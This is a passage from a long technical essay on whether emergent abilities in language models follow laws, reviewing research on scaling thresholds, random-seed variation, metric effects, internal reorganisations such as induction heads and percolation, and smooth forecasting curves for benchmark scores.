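The explanation is that training uses a model's limited capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text for a model of size M is A/M^α + C. One more unit of capacity then lowers this loss by about

αA / M^(α+1)

which shrinks as models grow. Using that capacity for a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact occurs in the training text. A model therefore learns the fact only if its frequency is above a threshold f, where

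f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Doubling the model's size lowers this threshold by more than half.

This comes closer to the melting-point formula than anything from 2022, because it predicts how a threshold moves. It also shows how an abrupt change can arise even when the metric doesn't create it. But the derivation assumes a learner that uses its capacity perfectly. Most of the evidence also concerns made-up facts, although Gu and colleagues found similar transitions in a few simple reasoning tasks.

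### A jump in each run and a slope in the average

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so a scaling curve can't show how much of a jump is due to chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds.

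In one task, models learned addition from numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 models split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. Depending on the seed, scores could jump suddenly or rise fairly steadily as model size increased.

Averaging scores across runs can hide a jump that is real in each run. Suppose every run scores either 2% or 90%, and only the share scoring 90% changes with model size.

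| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises by about 18 points at each step, but no run scores 20% or 55%. Someone who trained one model of each size would see a single jump 61% of the time, and otherwise a curve that falls back at least once. The single jump could come at any of the five steps, and only 23% of all curves would have it between sizes 3 and 4, where the most common score jumps.

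Anderson's synthetic sugar has the same feature, because its average handedness is zero even though every molecule is fully left- or right-handed. In the magnet whose spins all point the same way, an average of 0.76 means the whole magnet points up 88% of the time and down 12%.

In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs and their average score both mostly rose gradually with model size. The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. So the split isn't just a product of strict scoring.

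Across the whole population of runs, successes appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, though most runs still failed at that size. A skill can therefore become learnable at a much smaller scale than a typical run needs to learn it.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used two existing Qwen2.5 models. They gave the last layers new random parameters and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25%. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and the low-scoring group had not learned to answer with one of the listed options, so the split mostly reflected whether a model had learned the answer format, not how much it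 knew.

A grammar task gives better evidence of a change in kind. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The rule a six-layer model follows is a property of the whole model and predicts its answers to new sentences. That makes the rule closer to Anderson's new variables than a benchmark score is, but the evidence comes only from small models trained on artificial sentences.

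It is unclear how much the random seed matters in large models. Du and colleagues followed three models, each trained only once, and all three rose above chance on MMLU at about the same loss. That would be a coincidence if the seed mattered a lot, but three runs are too few to tell.

In 2025, Sun and Wang looked for jumps in a much larger group of models. They analysed public results for one set of 1,186 models and another of 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. The models came from many developers, who used different data and training methods. This result doesn't rule out jumps within a model family, because the overall trend would still be smooth if each family crossed a threshold at a different size.

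### The wrong answers matter too

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, and a continuous metric doesn't remove this problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the steps that turn a model's output into a score. The model first assigns the right answer a probability among all possible continuations of the text. The tester divides this by the total probability of the listed options, then checks whether the right option has the largest share.

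They did this for five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they instead used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Even fewer did for accuracy, and the Brier score, which is calculated from that share, did little or no better than the share itself.

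Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong ones 0.2 chooses correctly. If one wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model chooses wrongly, though the right option still has 0.4. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them has a probability close to that of the right option.

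Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues qualify the 2023 argument, also led by Schaeffer, which used the Brier score to remove jumps. The probability of the right answer alone is more predictable, but it can rise without the model getting better at picking that answer. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so researchers might be able to forecast both. They did not attempt this, and for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

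A benchmark's average score can also stay flat at chance level because opposite trends within the benchmark cancel out. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. Over a range of model sizes, these trends offset each other and the average stayed flat. The average climbed once both trends turned upward.

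### How many thresholds are there?

Lu and colleagues (2024) trace many of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This suggests fewer separate thresholds than the list implies. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, Lu's experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, a memory-based quiz on Hindu mythology and a test of grammar with made-up words. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, generally improved performance, but Lu and colleagues concluded that it did not produce genuine reasoning.

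If in-context learning explains the 67 jumps that Wei and colleagues counted in BIG-Bench, researchers would have been measuring one threshold many times. Once a model can learn from examples, its scores could rise above chance on many tests. Any new law would then describe in-context learning rather than individual tasks such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian.

The Basque experiment supports this view, because the model that lost most of its ability to learn from examples never showed the jump. But in-context learning can't be the only requirement. The largest GPT-3 model could add three-digit numbers but was still at chance on Word in Context, even with an example in the prompt. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt much like MMLU's, improved from the start while MMLU scores stayed at chance. Not all jumps need examples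 either, since GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition also rose steeply with none in the prompt.

Berti and colleagues question whether the findings of Lu and colleagues still apply, because later models do much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems. But a high score doesn't show where an ability comes from. To find out, researchers would have to test newer models with and without examples in the prompt, before and after instruction tuning.

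## 2023 to 2025: looking for a reorganisation inside the network

Two models can get the same addition scores even if one has memorised the sums and the other has learned to carry. If a level-specific law explains a benchmark jump, its variables must therefore be inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues likewise argue that outward behaviour cannot establish that a network has entered a new phase. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a new mechanism and a strict metric can both contribute to the same curve.

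A jump can have two main kinds of internal explanation. The first is combination, in which a task needs several skills, the model acquires them separately, and it succeeds once it has the last of them. This needs no new law. The second is reorganisation, in which the model begins to process text in a new way that helps with many tasks at once, and this change might involve a new law.

### A task that needs several skills

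Suppose that a question requires k skills and that a model has each of them with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it has them all is

q^k

With ten skills, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 2.8%, and raising it to 0.9 gives 35%. This is the formula for exact match with skills in place of tokens, and it is also a rule of probability. It likewise assumes independence. If a model always had either all ten skills or none, its chance of success would be q.

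A metric that gives partial credit can reveal progress that exact match hides, because it counts the correct tokens in a wrong answer. But when a task combines several skills, one missing skill may spoil the whole answer, and researchers then have to know which skill to test. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) mention a BIG-Bench task that asks for a checkmating move in chess. Only large models could find the move, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at suggesting legal moves.

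Krakauer and colleagues compare this kind of jump to a computer program that works only when its last part is in place. They don't consider the sudden improvement emergent.

### Sudden skills and smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use sudden skills to explain why the average loss falls so smoothly. They suppose that networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or doesn't. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. The share of predictions that rely on the kth quantum follows a power law:

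p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs a later one. Adding up those errors gives

L(n) − L∞ ∝ 1 / n^α

where L∞ is the loss of a network that has every quantum. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as a power law in size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. Each quantum causes a small sudden drop in the loss, and the average over a great many of them looks smooth.

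In this model, a task that needs quanta 10, 200 and 5,000 becomes possible when the network learns number 5,000. If we trained one network of each size, performance on the task would rise in a single step. The smoother curve q^k appears if chance affects which quanta a network learns and we average over many networks. A benchmark score jumps if its questions rely on quanta close together in the order, and rises gradually if those quanta are far apart.

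Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network receives 100 zeros and ones and must say whether three particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Knowing the digits in two of those positions doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. The total loss fell smoothly as networks grew or trained on more data, while the loss on each subtask stayed high and then dropped, roughly in order of how common the subtask was. Smooth scaling and sudden skills can therefore coexist, though the researchers had built separate skills and a power law into the data.

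The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For some tokens the loss fell suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that treating learning as gradual may be simpler. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to chance.

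The quantization model also predicts that if the scaling exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for size, which gives a prediction of 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training time.

If quanta exist, a list of the ones a network has learned would be a good coarse-grained variable, because researchers could use it to predict the network's answers without referring to individual parameters. Michaud and colleagues hope that quanta could play a role in deep learning like that of statistical physics. However, the power law in their model comes from how often each skill is needed to predict the training text, so it reflects the text at least as much as the network.

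### Induction heads

In one well-studied case, the way components combine explains when a reorganisation happens. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Anna Karenina" appears early in a text and "Anna" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "Karenina". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each one.

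*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as its induction heads formed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a later experiment in which researchers held selected internal signals fixed while a model trained. They traced the abrupt change to the interaction of three sub-circuits, each of which developed continuously. One copies information from the previous token, one searches for a match, and one copies the answer to the output.

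The abruptness here comes from how the circuit's parts combine, but the finished circuit is still a new mechanism that works on any repeated sequence. It also keeps working after some changes to its parts. If researchers disable the strongest induction head, weaker ones take over with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The percolation model

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) cites Anderson and calls an ability emergent if three conditions are met. Performance on a task that needs the ability must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve at the same time, and the model must at that point be learning a structure in the data that the ability depends on. This is closer to "More Is Different" than the definition by Wei and colleagues, because it requires a change in what the model has learned as well as in its scores.

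They tested the definition on an invented language with a simple grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties are divided into ten classes, and an entity can only have properties from its own class. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language links each entity to 15% of the properties in its class. A small transformer learned to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words.

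The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its scores on the other two tasks rose sharply soon afterwards. It took much longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Accuracy there stayed a little above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, and later climbed to between 30% and 35%. Memorised pairs could account for an accuracy of 20% at most, so the model must have begun to accept valid pairs it had never seen.

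Lubana and colleagues explain this last change with percolation, the theory of how connected clusters form in a network. They treat each entity and each property as a dot, and link two dots if they occur together in the training text. If the text describes both a man and a lawyer as tall, and also mentions a man walking, someone could follow the links from "lawyer" to "tall" to "man" to "walk" and conclude that lawyers can walk. As in a random network, a cluster that connects a large share of the dots forms only once there are enough links.

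A short calculation gives the point where this happens. With E entities, K properties and a probability p that any given pair has a link, an entity has links to about pK properties, and each property to about pE entities. Following the links from one entity to its properties and on to other entities therefore leads to about p²EK entities. The trail tends to die out if this number is below 1 and to keep growing if it is above 1, so the threshold is

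p = 1 / √(EK)

or about √(EK) links in total. For one class in the invented language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

The model sees more pairs as training continues, so the theory predicts that the number of steps needed will grow as the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should take twice as many steps. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point where accuracy on descriptions began to climb moved as predicted. The rise in the average probability of a valid description, a continuous metric, also moved as predicted.

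Unscrambling did not fit the prediction. For sentences with descriptions, the number of steps before improvement grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as many steps. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain this, though they suspect that other things the model is learning interfere.

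For descriptions, the percolation model is a promising candidate for a level-specific law. It has a new variable, the size of the largest cluster, and a formula for how the threshold moves. But the clusters are in the training data. Lubana and colleagues infer mainly from the language model's outputs that it has learned them, and did not identify corresponding clusters among its parameters. They also knew the graph in advance because they had designed the language, and it's unclear what the graph for English would be.

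### How BERT learns grammar

Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT on English text and looked directly at their attention. BERT is a 12-layer transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this specialisation by checking how well they could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical links from the attention patterns alone.

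In all three training runs, the measure of structure rose abruptly and then levelled off. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structure formed at the start of this drop. Later in the drop, performance improved sharply on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The same sequence appeared under continuous metrics, so strict scoring can't explain it.

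Chen and colleagues tested whether the structure mattered by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention to grammatical neighbours. The table shows the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
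| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The models with a penalty throughout showed no clear jump in either structure or grammar. They had a lower BLiMP score and a higher overall loss than the normal models. The higher loss doesn't seem enough to explain the lower score, because the models with a reward had an even higher loss and did as well on BLiMP as the normal ones. The structure therefore seems to help with grammar in particular.

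Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. This is a little too strong, because models trained with a penalty on the structure still scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers themselves say that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what the structure provides. Suppressing the structure briefly at the start of training helped slightly, perhaps because it gave the model time to learn other useful patterns.

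Krakauer and colleagues consider this study's finding a candidate for genuine emergence because the new structure seems to permit a simpler description of the model. The finding meets the test of a new variable fairly well. It is weaker on the test of a regularity stated in that variable, because models with extra structure were no better at grammar, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between structure and ability across random seeds.

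Other work has found internal changes that come before a rise in scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before its performance improved rapidly. Examining a model could therefore reveal a change while its score is still flat.

### Weight spectra and double descent

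Krakauer and colleagues also discuss double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the network grows. They don't count the peak itself as evidence of emergence, because it also occurs in linear regression. *Statistical Mechanics of Double Descent in Deep Learning* (2025) treats double descent in linear regression as a phase transition and calculates its critical exponents, the numbers that describe behaviour near such a transition. The mathematics of phase transitions can therefore apply to a very simple model.

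They are more impressed by a finding by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard about networks that process images. At the peak, the spectrum of the network's weights (its parameters) reportedly changes from an exponential curve to a power law. The spectrum shows how much of the variation in the weights lies along each of many independent directions, from largest to smallest.

An exponential spectrum falls much faster than a power law. If each value in an exponential spectrum is half the one before, the tenth is 1/512 of the first, whereas under the power law 1/k it is one tenth. An exponential spectrum therefore has a characteristic number of important directions, after which little is left, while a power law has no natural cutoff. Krakauer and colleagues take the change to mean that the network has acquired a new set of features for the task. If the peak is the one that appears as networks grow,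 the change would also be a rare case of a reorganisation linked to model size.

In September 2025 Krakauer and colleagues cited this work as in preparation, and Guth and Ménard do not seem to have published it since. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists no such paper under Guth's name. Without a paper, other researchers can't check which networks show the change or how sharp it is.

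Published work supports parts of the idea. Guth and Ménard (2024) found in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* that the main directions in the weights appear to be the same in networks trained on different collections of natural images, at least for a range of layers. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* derives a connection between power-law spectra and performance on new data for two simple kinds of network. Neither result shows that the spectrum changes form at the peak.

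### From training time to model size

Most of these changes happened while a single network trained, and most of the networks were small or learned from artificial data. Wei and colleagues instead compared finished models of different sizes. A change during training can explain a jump between sizes only if the smaller models finish training without going through it.

Induction heads probably fail this condition for GPT-3's addition. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, at least 60 times as many as the models studied by Olsson and colleagues needed to form induction heads. Even the smallest GPT-3 model had presumably formed them long before its training ended, yet it could barely add.

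*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of other attention patterns, does connect training time with model size. It examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. On a task that involved repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all those with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, so if all models train for the same number of steps, a larger share of the large ones will have the ability at the end.

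In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model. At the same time, several attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the version from just before the rise and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from just after the rise. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the new patterns caused it.

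They also trained small transformers on an artificial task much like the one with odd and even numbers of ones. The loss normally fell in sudden steps, but when they built in the correct attention pattern from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. The delay therefore came from the difficulty of finding the pattern. However, these experiments use much simpler tasks than a benchmark such as MMLU, and the main experiments test a single prompt at a time.

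For larger models the evidence is only correlational. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. They measured the effective number of directions in which a model's internal signals vary:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

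where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100.

While the loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- or threefold, and then shrank again. Scores on TriviaQA rose mainly during the last of these phases. GPT-3's scores on the same benchmark improved fairly evenly with model size, so a benchmark can improve gradually across sizes but unevenly during training. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) finds a more gradual internal change in OLMo-2, whose neurons progressively acquired information relevant to MMLU.

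As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have traced a benchmark jump between large models of different sizes to a reorganisation inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that researchers have not shown that quantitative results from small-scale experiments on sudden learning carry over to large-scale training.

A test by Li and colleagues suggests that a few directions are not enough to describe what a large model does, despite the shrinking rank. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 97% to 16%. Accuracy stayed at 97% when they removed those ten and kept the rest.

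## 2024 to 2026: smooth regularities behind the jumps

The formula for the melting point of ice predicts how that threshold moves when conditions change. No internal reorganisation found so far lets researchers make the same kind of prediction about benchmark jumps between large models. Several groups have come closer with smooth curves that relate a model's score on one task to a measure of its general capability. If anything in this field resembles Anderson's laws, these curves may be better candidates than the jumps.

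### Three dimensions for 77 models

A single family of language models rarely has enough members to show the shape of a scaling curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 publicly available models from 21 families. Some families gain more ability than others from the same training compute, so the researchers compared models using a measure built from their scores on eight standard benchmarks rather than compute alone. The benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

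Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then further sums that each capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpret the first as general ability, the second as reasoning in mathematics and code, and the third as programming.

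Two relations then link compute to a score on a new task:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

score ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Here C is training compute, S stands for the three components, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The values of θ and ν differ between families, while β and α differ between tasks but are the same for every family. A threshold measured in compute can therefore differ between families even though the curve from S to the score stays the same. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

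Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² operations) and forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 models could already do the problems. The forecasts were often accurate about where scores would start to rise sharply, even though the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves as predictions. These held up well that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

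They measured forecast error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, and repeated the test while holding back 5% to 60% of the models. In seven of the eight comparisons, the three components gave much lower errors overall than training compute or model size did.

The published curves also show how much steepness varies between tasks. The compute requirements in the table come from these curves and assume that a model turns compute into ability as efficiently as Llama 2.

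| Task | Compute for a score of 50% (FLOPs) | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4 × 10²² | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1 × 10²³ | 95-fold |
| Questions in Persian | 4 × 10²⁴ | 78-fold |
| Unscrambling words | 1 × 10²⁴ | 160-fold |

The two largest GPT-3 models differ 13-fold in compute. The whole rise in subtraction performance could fit within that gap and look like a jump, while the rise in performance on unscrambling words could not. Yet both curves have the same mathematical form and differ only in two fitted numbers.

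On a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, the method predicted the rise but not its exact course, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests a similar skill. The method also requires the new model's scores on those benchmarks. For a model not yet trained, researchers must first predict the scores from compute within its own family, which is harder. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated directly from compute within the OPT and Qwen1.5 families, their forecasts for each family were accurate on one task and poor on another.

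### One capability number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduce each model to a single number. They fitted a curve to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(a(c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty: if they are all about equally hard, models start to solve most of them at about the same time, and the curve is steep. Nobody took the same tests across the whole range of models, but the benchmarks overlap enough to put GPT-4 and much newer models on one scale.

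The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 a year, although the fit used no information about dates or compute.

Suppose that a benchmark has difficulty d = 2 and slope a = 6, and that capability c grows by exactly 0.55 a year. A score of 5% corresponds to a(c − d) = ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and a score of 95% corresponds to +2.94. Capability must therefore rise by 5.89/6, or 0.98, to move the score from 5% to 95%, which takes 1.8 years.

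| Year | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.45 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 2.28 | 84% |
| 3 | 2.55 | 96% |

Capability rises by the same amount every half-year, but the score gains less than one point in the first and 34 in the fourth. With a slope of 12, the score would rise from 5% to 95% in under 11 months.

Scores on a real benchmark also flatten near the top. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, then only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The newsletter puts the highest possible honest score at about 93% because some of the questions contain errors.

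The capability number predicts a model's "time horizon", which is not among the benchmarks used to calculate it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the time horizon as the length of task (measured by how long people take) that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the capability number accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data to compare. This is good evidence that the number is more than a restatement of the benchmark scores.

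### Forecasts from models that seem to fail

These curves are least reliable on the hardest tasks. If every existing model scores close to zero on a benchmark, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and many combinations of slope and difficulty fit equally well. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Two groups have looked for ways to get more information from models that seem unable to do a task.

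Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used a method called PassUntil, which draws random answers from the model to a question until a set number r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts, enough to detect success rates of about one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

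They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that these tiny success rates improved steadily with size. On some tasks the rates followed

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters. This is the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for accuracy, and it implies that log(−log(success rate)) falls in a straight line as log N rises, so researchers can extend the line to a larger model. Hu and colleagues predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval before training it, and the prediction deviated from the result by 0.05%. Because hard and easy questions improve at different rates, they also recommend fitting a separate curve to each question and then averaging.

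On other tasks, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and suspect that several circuits inside the network contribute to it. They reject the explanation that these tasks merely require several reasoning steps. So a success rate can be measurable and smooth at every model size and still be hard to extrapolate. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses obscure the small improvements it is meant to detect.

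Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, can handle multiple choice. They finetune small models, meaning that they train them further on examples of the task. A finetuned model rises above chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more finetuning examples shift the threshold further. If L is the loss from general training, the score follows

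score = A max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score below the threshold, E is the loss at the threshold and A is the slope above it. This has the same flat-then-rising shape as the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues had found earlier that year. Snell and colleagues add a formula for how the threshold moves with the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

They fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, almost all of which scored near chance without finetuning. They then reduced D to the number of examples in a normal prompt to predict where untuned models would start to score above chance, and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

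On MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. This margin is wider than it sounds, because with the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, lowering a loss of 2 by 0.1 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. But several predictions were much closer than 0.1.

On MMLU, the forecast could use models with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The limit was 3.9 times less on GSM8K and only about 2 times less on the other two benchmarks. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks where models already scored above chance.

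Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a model of this family would rise above chance at about 325 billion parameters, but no such model exists to test this. They don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a reorganisation inside the network or bring out an ability the model already has.

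### Applying the four tests

These regularities do better than the jumps on the first three tests drawn from Anderson's essay. The capability number describes the whole model, since no single parameter or layer has a capability of 2.65. It summarises thousands of answers and helps to predict others, as a coarse-grained variable should. The sigmoid is a regularity stated in terms of that variable, and it holds fairly well across many model families whose developers used different data and designs. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit by Ho and colleagues explains 71% of the variation on average.

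Whether the regularities pass the test of practical reach depends on what counts as a small case. If it means a weaker model, they fail, because researchers value these curves for letting them forecast stronger models from weaker ones. But they pass if it means a model's parameters, since nobody has calculated a model's capability, or the slope of a benchmark, from those. Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent only if smaller models don't reveal it in advance, so the more successfully these curves forecast an ability, the less it fits that definition, even though the curves themselves look more like laws.

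The explanation of benchmark thresholds is weaker than the melting-point formula because researchers must estimate a benchmark's difficulty and slope from the same scores they want to explain, whereas physicists can measure the properties of ice separately. Snell and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they locate a threshold using only models that have not crossed it.

### Are the dimensions more than a summary?

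A sceptic could say that the capability number only records that models good at one test tend to be good at others. A short calculation shows how little a large first component proves. If T tests vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share

(1 + (T − 1)r) / T

of the variation. With eight tests, a correlation of 0.77 between each pair is enough to give 80%. The correlation could come from one underlying ability, but it could also come from eight separate skills that all improve when a developer uses more compute and better text. Ruan and colleagues note a similarity to item response theory, which psychologists use to infer abilities from answers to test questions. The same ambiguity arises there.

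The components also depend on how the analysis is done. Ruan and colleagues got different dimensions when they split the same scores with a different mathematical method. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the capability number. Their single number also misses some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

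The lack of a known mechanism is not a decisive objection to calling these regularities laws, since people used the gas laws long before anyone could derive them from the motion of molecules. A more serious objection is that some of the regularities broke when developers changed how they trained models.

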